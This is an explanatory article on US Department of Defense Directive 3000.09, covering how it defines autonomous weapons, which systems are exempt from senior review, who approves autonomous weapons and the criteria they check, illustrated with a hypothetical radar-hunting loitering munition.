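# Senior review of autonomous weapons under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

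## What is Directive 3000.09, and what does it count as an autonomous weapon?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's internal policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no help from a person. The department first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It governs how the armed services design, test and use such weapons. Under its best-known provision, the senior review, three named senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters operational use, unless an exemption applies.

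A Department of Defense directive is an order from the top of the department to everyone below. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), binds the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, the defence agencies and every other organisation within the department. It does not cover other agencies, such as the CIA. Kathleen Hicks approved the January 2023 text as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official. Ashton Carter held the same post when he signed the original on 21 November 2012, as Breaking Defense reported.

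Congress did not vote on either version of the directive, and the department can replace it without congressional approval. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) mentions that Congress could still write the directive's requirements into law. The president can also order changes. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Donald Trump gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update and called for a review every year. Readers who need the current rule can check the department's Directives Division website for a version issued after January 2023.

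The department said in 2012 that the directive's purpose was to guard against accidents. The Federation of American Scientists, writing the week after the policy came out, quoted its aim of minimising failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". The 2023 glossary defines an unintended engagement as an attack on people or things that no commander or operator meant to hit, including unacceptable collateral damage. The department's list of causes of failure includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and cyber attack. It does not include a machine's choice of target as a problem in itself. The department could reach the lowest possible risk only by never firing, so it aims instead for "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

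Such weapons were already in service by then. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn point out that the department fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns in the 1980s. Both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human.

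### Who selects the target

Under the directive's 2023 glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". An operator is a person who runs the weapon or the platform that carries it. Target selection is "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

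A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set of potential targets, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, one formation of tanks or one flotilla. A general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, does not qualify. If an officer sees a column of tanks on a road and fires a weapon that will choose among the vehicles in that column, she has selected the group, and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If she instead sends the weapon to search a valley and attack any tank of a particular model it finds there, nobody has selected a specific group, and the weapon is autonomous.

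The department defines operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems as autonomous weapons whose operators must be able to "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has failed. They still count as autonomous because they need no human input to select a target and fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the categories to a popular set of labels: a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of an autonomous one. These labels make supervised weapons look separate from autonomous ones, although the directive defines them as a subset.

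The sophistication of a weapon's software does not affect whether the directive counts it as autonomous. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that is decades old. In its autonomous mode, it circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for a signal that matches its stored library of enemy radars, homes in on the source and attacks. The Harpy needs only traditional software to do this, yet it is plainly an autonomous weapon. A new missile with the best image recognition in the world would be semi-autonomous if it homed in on one ship that a sailor had picked. Autonomous steering does not make a weapon autonomous under the directive either. Allen noted that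 using AI to improve how hypersonic weapons fly, which a Pentagon official discussed in 2020, has no bearing on the directive.

The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on doctrine and training, because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use. For example, a missile that locks on after launch switches on its seeker in flight and finds the target by itself. The department classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the targets they selected will be in the seeker's view. The hardware need not guarantee this, so a crew could presumably fire the same missile into an area where it had selected no targets, and the missile would attack whatever its seeker recognised. The 2023 text requires combatant commanders to use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous,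 but compliance depends on the commanders.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather treat autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. They think the 2026 rupture between the department and the AI company Anthropic was partly about vocabulary, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean something different from the department's own term. A scale probably describes the engineering more accurately, but an approval rule needs a threshold, and "select and engage" provides one.

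In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive's test depends on what a system does, yet people apply it only to the drone or the munition. They want the test to cover the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike, because they expect the decision to kill to be made increasingly in that software. The proposal is persuasive, but it would require rewording the directive, because the 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Horowitz and Kahn don't count today's targeting software as an autonomous weapon because people still decide whether to pass its recommendations on to the units that fire.

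### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", whether or not the weapon goes to senior review. The directive's glossary doesn't define this phrase. The closest thing to an official explanation is an August 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. In it, the government wrote that "appropriate" is a "flexible term" because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the domain and the type of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon.

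Judgment in this sense is a looser requirement than control. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person must assess the situation in which the weapon will be used and decide to deploy it. After that, the weapon may act on its own. For example, a commander launching a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy would judge beforehand whether enemy radars were in the area, what else there might emit a similar signal, and how long the drone should search. She could meet the standard without looking at each radar before the drone struck it.

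The design rules are consistent with the idea that people exercise judgment mostly in advance. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. Its controls must be understandable to a trained operator, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

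Because the wording is flexible, nobody can point to a minimum level of human judgment that it requires. Two officials could agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree on whether it leaves enough room for human judgment, and the text would not settle the matter. Legislators have not clarified the standard so far. The Senate's draft defence bill of 2026 uses the same phrase for attacks that the military plans with AI, but according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, it does not detail what that judgment would look like. A firmer rule has drawbacks too. If an operator had to approve every shot, the department would have to give up the automatic fire of its missile defences, which are useful because they react faster than a person can.

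US policy neither bans lethal autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. The Congressional Research Service has corrected "a number of news reports" that said such weapons were banned. Officers have also misstated the policy. Allen's article for CSIS quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the department's joint counter-drone office, who said in February 2021 that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. Allen writes that Pelini was "simply wrong". Two months after Pelini's remark, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that lethal force against a human being needed a human in the decision, which he thought was "well within our current policies".

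The misreading has continued after the 2023 revision. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may be true in practice, but it is wrong about the directive unless being in the loop only means having switched the weapon on.

Pelini's misreading could have held back weapons that the department allows, because his office worked on defences against drones, where the directive permits autonomy and exempts some systems from senior review. A member of the public who makes the same mistake will think the directive prohibits weapons for which it only sets an approval procedure.

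### From design to fielding

The two approvals in the senior review come at fixed points in a weapon's progress from idea to use. The first comes before formal development, which starts after engineers have worked up a design and tried out the riskier technology. For the largest projects, which the department calls major defense acquisition programs, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering the product that the services will buy. For other projects, it starts after the preliminary design review, a check on the basic design at the end of the technology phase. A team can therefore do a good deal of research and prototyping on an autonomous weapon before it needs the first approval.

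Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments", whatever the acquisition route. A prototype that a unit receives for use in real operations counts as fielded, so it needs the second approval.

Testing takes place during development and continues after it. Developmental tests show whether a system works as designed, and operational tests show whether it works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The Department of Defense requires both for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, along with an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed or foresaw. If a system is changed after the first round of operational testing, it needs further tests to confirm that its critical safety features still work.

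Lawyers also review every weapon that the department intends to buy or modify. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the 2023 text makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for ensuring that this review covers all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The lawyers decide whether the weapon is lawful, while the senior officials must also be satisfied with things such as the quality of the tests and the controls. A weapon that needs the officials' approval must also have a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. A weapon exempt from senior review does not need their approval, but it must still undergo legal review and testing and meet the human judgment standard.

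## Which weapons need senior approval, and which are exempt?

Autonomous weapons require senior review unless they fall outside Directive 3000.09 or under one of its four exemptions. Weapons outside the directive are not subject to any of its rules on human judgment, testing or controls. Exempt weapons do not need senior approval but are still subject to the other rules. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

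### What lies outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or any system that is not a weapon system.

Some of these exclusions are easy to understand because no machine selects a target. An unguided shell falls roughly where the gunners aimed it, and a wire-guided missile goes where its operator steers it. The exclusion of mines and cyber weapons is harder to reconcile with the definition of an autonomous weapon. A mine lies unattended until something sets it off, and malicious code can spread and do damage without further instructions. In a 2022 article for CSIS, Allen describes cyber weapons as a category of autonomous weapon that dozens of militaries already use. Mines and cyber weapons are still regulated, because the United States has separate policies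 on mines and on cyber operations.

The directive does not cover an autonomous surveillance drone unless it is armed. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the 2023 text with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, recalled the complaint that early armed drones had escaped proper scrutiny because the military first flew them without weapons. Under the 2023 text, arming a surveillance drone and letting it select and engage targets would make it a new autonomous weapon, which would need senior approval unless an exemption applied.

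### The four exemptions

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review unless the department intends them to function as autonomous weapons in some mode. This is probably the widest exemption in practice, because it covers any guided weapon whose operator always picks the target. A missile with one mode for striking a chosen ship and another for finding and attacking any warship in an area would need approval, even if crews rarely used the second mode.

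Some autonomous defensive weapons are exempt from senior approval. To qualify, a weapon must target materiel (equipment) rather than people, and an operator must be able to step in and stop it. It must also provide local defence for an installation with personnel, such as an air base, or a platform with people on board, such as a ship. The attacks it defends against must be time-critical or numerous enough to overwhelm the defenders. The weapon does not have to be next to what it protects, because the department allows "networked defense". For example, a launcher in one valley could guard a base in the next.

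A similar exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against materiel targets. It does not mention local defence or a time-critical or saturation attack, so on paper the exemption is broader for a weapon guarding an uncrewed boat than for one guarding a crewed destroyer.

The remaining exemption is for autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. It does not require human supervision, so a jammer that finds hostile drones and cuts their radio links by itself would presumably qualify. An autonomous weapon that targets people needs senior approval even if it cannot kill them. For example, a device that picked people out of a crowd by itself and dazzled them with a light would need approval. The requirement is therefore broader than Breaking Defense's summary, which described the triggers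 for review as chiefly a high degree of autonomy and the potential to kill.

The directive does not make clear whether equipment with people inside, such as a crewed aircraft, tank or boat, counts as a materiel target. Its glossary refers readers to the department's general dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "materiel". If a crewed aircraft counts, an exempt weapon may shoot it down without an operator having selected it. Otherwise, an air defence system that fires automatically at crewed aircraft needs a review.

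### The flow chart

In 2022 Allen urged the department to publish a diagram of which weapons need the review, and the 2023 directive has one. It starts at the point where someone proposes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or a modification of an existing one, for formal development or fielding. There are four questions about the weapon:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover it, or does the department intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
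2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel in order to defend crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only to materiel?

If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process without senior review. If every answer is no, it goes to the senior reviewers, and the department may not develop or field it if they reject it. The department asks the same questions before development and again before fielding, so a weapon that was exempt as a design can still need review before it is fielded.

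A new version of an approved weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the original's, to the point of falling outside what the officials approved. The department gives no measure of a substantial difference, so a team that retrains its weapon's image recognition on new data has to judge whether the change is big enough to need new approvals, or ask for advice.

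### A radar-hunting munition

Suppose the Army develops a small loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds its target and dives into it, and fits it with a radar-seeking sensor like the Harpy's.

On one mission, intelligence officers have located an enemy air defence radar beside a bridge. An operator selects that radar, enters its position and confines the munition to a circle 500 metres across that contains no other radar. The munition flies there, waits for the radar to switch on, and strikes. It times the strike and steers itself, but it is semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* likewise states that a loitering munition is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for a good moment to hit a target a person designated. If the Army intends to use the munition only in this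 way, the answer to the chart's opening question is yes, so no senior review takes place.

On another mission, nobody knows where the radars are. The operator draws a box 30 kilometres on each side and orders the munition to attack any radar of a certain model inside it. A model of radar is not a specific target group, so the same munition is now autonomous. It is not defending a base, a ship or an uncrewed vehicle, and it attacks by exploding, so the answer to every question on the chart is no and the Army needs senior approval.

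The size of the search area is a clue to a weapon's classification but does not determine it. An operator who draws a box of only one kilometre around a wood where she thinks there might be a radar is still sending the weapon to find a target that nobody has picked. However, a munition that can recognise one particular radar by its signal might search a wide area for it and remain semi-autonomous.

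The munition could come to need senior review at several points in its life. If the manufacturer builds in an area-search mode that the Army means to use, the weapon has both kinds of mode and needs approval before formal development, even if the first units to receive it train only on radars they have already located. If the Army buys it without that mode and adds the mode two years later in a software update, the update needs senior review because it turns an exempt weapon into an autonomous one that has never been through that review.

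A commander could also leave the software unchanged and have the operator enter a 30-kilometre box instead of a 500-metre circle. The department makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, but the directive does not require the munition's software to reject the larger box.

A change of use can also make the munition exempt again. Engineers could replace the radar sensor with one that detects drones, and the Army could keep the munition circling over a base to ram incoming attack drones while an operator stood ready to call it off. It would then need no senior review, even though it would select its own targets.

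The line is harder to draw when targets move. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online national security law journal Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have since scattered to find cover. The article says that letting the swarm hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of target. If the swarm then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the strike was responsible.

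The department rules out general classes of target but, as Just Security points out, has not specified how tightly bounded a target group must be. The most natural reading is probably that the operator's choice fixes the members of the group. Drones that could tell the tanks in the original formation from others would then still be semi-autonomous after the formation broke up, while drones that could only recognise the model of tank would not. Even this reading leaves a gap, because the department's rule for homing munitions is only that tactics should "maximize the probability" of the seeker seeing the right targets. The chance that a tank in view is one of the original tanks falls with every minute of flight, and the directive sets no minimum. Just Security recommends that the department address such cases in the update the president ordered in June, without rewriting the definitions from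 scratch.

### Where real weapons fall

The department seldom discloses how it classifies a particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Most claims about whether a particular weapon needs senior approval or is exempt are therefore inferences from what officials, manufacturers and reporters have made public.

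Phalanx, the Navy's close-in gun, is the clearest example of an autonomous weapon that fits an exemption. Its radar finds an incoming missile and, in automatic mode, the gun fires without a sailor approving the target, though the crew can stop it. It qualifies because it protects a crewed ship from an attack that may leave only seconds to respond. Patriot fits the same exemption when it runs automatically to defend a base against missiles, though its operators can also choose to approve each engagement. Both weapons are also older than the directive, and an old weapon that nobody modifies would never reach the point of needing a review.

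Fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves after launch, are semi-autonomous when crews use them as doctrine prescribes. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is harder to classify. A person assigns its target before launch, and the missile can then route itself around air defences and find the ship with its own sensors, even if it loses its data link. The department has described it as semi-autonomous, which is correct if the missile looks only for a ship or flotilla that a person selected. But outsiders cannot check this classification because the public does not know how the missile's software identifies the assigned target in a crowded sea, or what the missile does if no vessel matches.

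Armed drones with automatic terminal guidance, in which software steers the final approach, are normally semi-autonomous because an operator has already picked the target. Just Security cites as an example earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, which could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their radio link. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 had software that could also, among other things, identify and prioritise targets, but operators still chose the final target groups on their screens.

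The American company Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones seem to be semi-autonomous by choice. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, and Anduril has advertised them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. If a change of settings would let the drones attack without that decision, they would still be exempt as long as the department did not intend to use them that way. An inspector might therefore be unable to tell from the software whether they were exempt.

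Evidence about foreign weapons is patchy too. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U drone autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. In a 2026 CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande call the V2U "fully autonomous" but also write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone. The US military would need senior approval for a drone with the abilities attributed to the V2U.

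### Intended use and risk

The exemptions depend mainly on how the department intends to use a weapon. Limits such as the one on attacking people reduce the danger, but no exemption depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An air defence battery beside a busy flight path is exempt even though an error could kill everyone on an aircraft, whereas the radar-hunting munition needs approval even to search an empty desert.

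Patriot batteries made such errors during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified each aircraft as an enemy missile. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew's training had focused on generic threats and done little to help them spot false alarms. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, noted that Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software.

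Patriot is a kind of defensive system that is now exempt, and the exemption relies on an operator who can intervene. The shootdowns suggest that an operator can be present and still miss the system's mistake. It is hard to say whether a senior review would have saved the airmen. Reviewers must examine training and controls before fielding, so they would have covered some of the relevant issues. But Patriot had already been used in one war, and a review of paperwork and test results might have missed a problem that appeared when many friendly aircraft were flying.

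Senior officials approve a type of weapon long before any attack and do not approve individual shots. The usual argument for treating defensive weapons differently is that a crew facing a saturation attack of, say, 30 missiles has no time to approve each shot. That is a good reason to let the weapon fire automatically, but it gives little reason to skip the senior review.

A stronger argument for the exemption is that militaries have used such weapons for decades. Allen counts missile defence and cyber weapons among the uses of autonomy that are already widespread and broadly accepted, and reviewing a familiar kind of gun is arguably a poor use of time for three of the department's most senior officials. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty banning some autonomous weapons, allows that an exception for defence against such attacks "may be legitimate". But the exemption does not require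 a track record. A new counter-drone weapon that relies on machine learning qualifies on the same terms as Phalanx, even though the department can learn little from Phalanx's decades of service about how the new weapon will behave.

Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review. The national security law site Lawfare describes the senior review as an extra level of scrutiny on top of the department's usual procedures, so the effect of an exemption depends on how thorough those procedures are. For counter-drone weapons, they are under pressure. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told officials in a memo of 5 November to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews still go to the department's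 Office of the General Counsel, but the instruction gives officials a reason not to ask for more time to examine a weapon.

Semi-autonomous weapons can also hit the wrong target. In a June 2026 letter about the planned update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect US troops from friendly fire by both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. He warned that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating systems that the department had fielded hastily. Even when a human chooses the target, an enemy decoy might draw the missile away from it.

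### Who decides that a weapon is exempt?

The organisation that wants a weapon is the first to decide whether it needs senior approval. The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit any autonomous weapon "for which approval is required", and they make that initial judgement themselves. They can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a body of officials who support the senior reviewers, but the directive does not require them to. A programme manager with a tight schedule has a reason to classify the weapon as semi-autonomous, because doing so could avoid the review.

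The main safeguard is a duty to keep a record. Under paragraph 2.2.b, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees how the department buys weapons, must ensure that its acquisition guidance requires programmes to document any finding that a weapon is exempt. The documentation "should occur before formal development and again before fielding", however the department buys the weapon. If a supposedly semi-autonomous missile later picks its own target, investigators ought to be able to find the written explanation of why it needed no senior review.

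The paragraph does not specify who signs the document, what evidence it must contain or whether anyone outside the programme must read it. It also does not require programmes to send the senior reviewers a copy. A mistaken classification could therefore go unnoticed until something went wrong.

Human Rights Watch asked for more clarity about which person or agency decides whether a weapon needs review. A Pentagon official had told campaign groups at a January 2023 briefing that the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see how they fell under the directive. This suggests that headquarters officials sometimes help classify weapons at an early stage. These conversations are useful, but they depend on someone bringing up the weapons that may need review.

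It is practical for the services to decide first whether a weapon is exempt, because they know their designs best and the department has so many guided weapons that a central office would spend most of its time confirming obvious answers. Sending the exemption records to the working group would take little effort. The group could then pick out the doubtful ones, and someone other than the weapon's sponsor would have looked at the records.

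### Software that recommends targets

The directive does not cover software that suggests targets to people, as long as the software is not a weapon system. One likely example is the Maven Smart System, which the department made a formal programme in March 2026 and which Bondar and Mande describe in their paper for CSIS as built for intelligence and targeting. Software of this kind might flag a truck as a missile launcher, and an operator might accept the suggestion and fire a guided missile at the truck. The missile is exempt because a person selected its target, and the software is excluded because it is not a weapon system. Neither needs senior review, even if the operator had ten seconds to decide and no other way to find out what the truck was.

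Defenders of the present line can rightly point out that under the directive a person still decides to strike and must obey the law of war in doing so, but this is reassuring only if that person has a real chance to say no. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics gave this warning about AI targeting results at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. The department appears to want more AI targeting. Drawing on Bloomberg's account of internal documents, Amoussou (2026) reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that a targeting doctrine approved in April opened the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

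Further automation could bring some of this software under the current directive. If a program passed targets straight to armed drones with no operator deciding in between, the program and the drones together would select and engage targets, as an autonomous weapon does. The department already accepts that a weapon can be part of a network, since its exemption for base defence covers weapons stationed elsewhere. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI agents that plan and carry out actions in several steps. Under the current wording, an agent would probably be excluded software if it drafted a strike and waited for a commander to approve the target, but part of an autonomous weapon if it picked the target and ordered the strike itself.

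## Who approves an autonomous weapon, and what must they verify?

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretaries of Defense for Policy and for Research and Engineering. Before fielding, the weapon needs a second approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment.

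The organisation that wants the weapon requests approval. Suppose the Army wants to develop the radar-hunting munition with a wide-area search mode, which would require senior approval. Under the 2023 directive, the Army must send its request to the Under Secretary for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, before the decision to enter formal development. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the three reviewers check the munition against seven criteria.

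If the reviewers approve the munition, it returns to the ordinary acquisition process, where it still needs funding and must pass the other reviews required of any new weapon. If they refuse, the Army may not go ahead. Once engineers have built and tested the munition, the Army must submit it again before fielding, and the reviewers check it against a different list of seven criteria.

### What each office brings

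The Under Secretary for Policy advises the Secretary of Defense on strategy and on relations with other countries' militaries. The office oversees policy on autonomous weapons, issues guidance on how to apply the directive and approves the department's position on selling such weapons abroad. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The policy office has a clear interest in whether a weapon is consistent with what American diplomats tell other governments. It also has more control over the procedure than the other offices, because it receives the requests, appoints the working group's chair and approves the group's charter.

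The Vice Chairman is the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces and the only reviewer who is a serving military officer. He or she is deputy to the Chairman, who assesses military requirements for autonomous weapons and publishes the doctrine for using them in joint operations. The Vice Chairman is therefore well placed to judge whether a weapon solves a real military problem and whether troops could use it as its designers imagine.

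Research and Engineering oversees the standards for developmental tests and evaluates the tests, so it should know best whether a design is likely to work. It also promotes new technology across the department, which might make it reluctant to stop a promising weapon. In February 2026, when Emil Michael led the office, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) reported that congressional auditors had found he had little guarantee that the services' own research projects matched his priorities. His office has more control over autonomous weapons that need senior review, since a service normally needs its approval to take one into formal development.

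Acquisition and Sustainment oversees how the department buys and maintains weapons. It joins the review once a working weapon exists and the remaining questions are more practical, such as whether the department can keep the software up to date for decades. Because the reviewer changes, the under secretary who accepted the test plan does not decide whether the results are good enough. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman take part in both reviews, but formal development can take years, and other people may hold both posts by the second.

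Several officials with relevant expertise have no vote. The General Counsel coordinates on the legal review. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons under that office's oversight have met the standards for realistic testing. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons. These officials can still influence the outcome. For example, the reviewers cannot properly approve a weapon for fielding until its legal review is complete, so unresolved doubts among the lawyers could delay approval.

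### The working group

These officials are represented in the working group, which has members from ten offices. Besides the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the test director and the AI chief, it includes four parts of the Joint Staff: strategy and plans, communications and cyber, force structure, and the Chairman's legal counsel. All members must be federal employees or active-duty service members, so manufacturers' engineers and academics can't join.

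The group helps the reviewers consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests" before each decision. It also advises services and agencies, which can ask whether a weapon needs senior approval or what problems the reviewers are likely to raise. This advice could save a programme a lot of time, because a designer can add a cut-off switch or a better display far more easily before the preliminary design review than after it.

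Scharre points out that the group does not decide cases, and describes its broad membership as fairly typical of the department's internal processes. The military departments have no seats, which makes sense because they are usually the applicants. It is odder that the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness has no seat, because that office oversees training policy for autonomous weapons and the reviewers must check training before they approve a weapon for fielding.

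### From plans to results

The first list of criteria mostly covers designs and plans, and the second mostly covers what the service has built, tested and taught. Some subjects appear on only one list.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate human judgment in the way the service expects to plan and carry out attacks | The service has demonstrated that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow such judgment, and careful and lawful use |
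| Time and area | The weapon finishes within the limits its users intend, breaks off, or gets further input from an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for the risk | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | The protections are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures |
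| Testing | Plans exist for sufficiently demanding, realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training | No separate item | Adequate training and doctrine exist, and operators and commanders use them to understand the weapon's limits |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and turn functions on and off |
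| AI, if the weapon has any | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles and strategy | The use of AI will be consistent with both |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

To judge the munition's design, the reviewers might ask whether an officer can set the search area, duration and model of radar, and whether she will have enough information to choose them sensibly. Before fielding, they need evidence that officers can do this in practice. A good demonstration would use ordinary crews, because the manufacturer's engineers already know what the weapon will do.

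The directive does not define "appropriate" human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a more concrete alternative in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, which would require, among other things, supervision by human operators, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected its targets. Reviewers could check for these features much more easily than they could measure judgment. But a strict rule on supervision might exclude a munition that has to operate where the enemy jams its radio link.

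The safety criterion covers deliberate interference as well as accidents. For instance, anti-tamper mechanisms make it harder for someone who captures a weapon to study or alter it. Before fielding, the reviewers check the monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. If a country near the battlefield installed a weather radar with a signal like the enemy's, someone would need to notice before the munition mistook the radar for a target.

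The testing plan has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference, so a missile with a large warhead needs more demanding tests than a small jammer. The criterion for fielding calls for tests that "assess" the weapon's performance but does not specify what result the weapon must achieve. A reviewer would surely refuse a weapon that did badly, but has to decide what counts as bad performance. It is also unclear whether tests can support that decision. There may soon be less money for testing, because the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the operational test office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

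The AI criterion refers to two other documents, the department's AI Ethical Principles and the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The principles, adopted in February 2020, call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, which includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress dates the strategy to June 2022 and refers to the version in effect on 1 January 2025. But the directive names no version, so the department could presumably change what this criterion requires by rewriting the strategy.

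This criterion also relies the most on trust before fielding. A service has to show that it has installed the safety features and completed the legal review, but the reviewers need only verify that its use of AI "will be consistent" with the principles and the strategy. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reported in October that a congressional watchdog had found officials who said that AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition. If current projects fall short of the guidelines, a promise that a new weapon will follow them is weak evidence that it will.

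This criterion does not apply to weapons without AI. If the Army's munition used traditional software to match signals against a stored library, as the Harpy does, the reviewers would check six criteria at each stage instead of seven.

### Time, area and bystanders

The radar-hunting munition would probably have the most difficulty meeting the criteria on time and area and on risk to non-targets, because nobody looks at each radar before the munition strikes.

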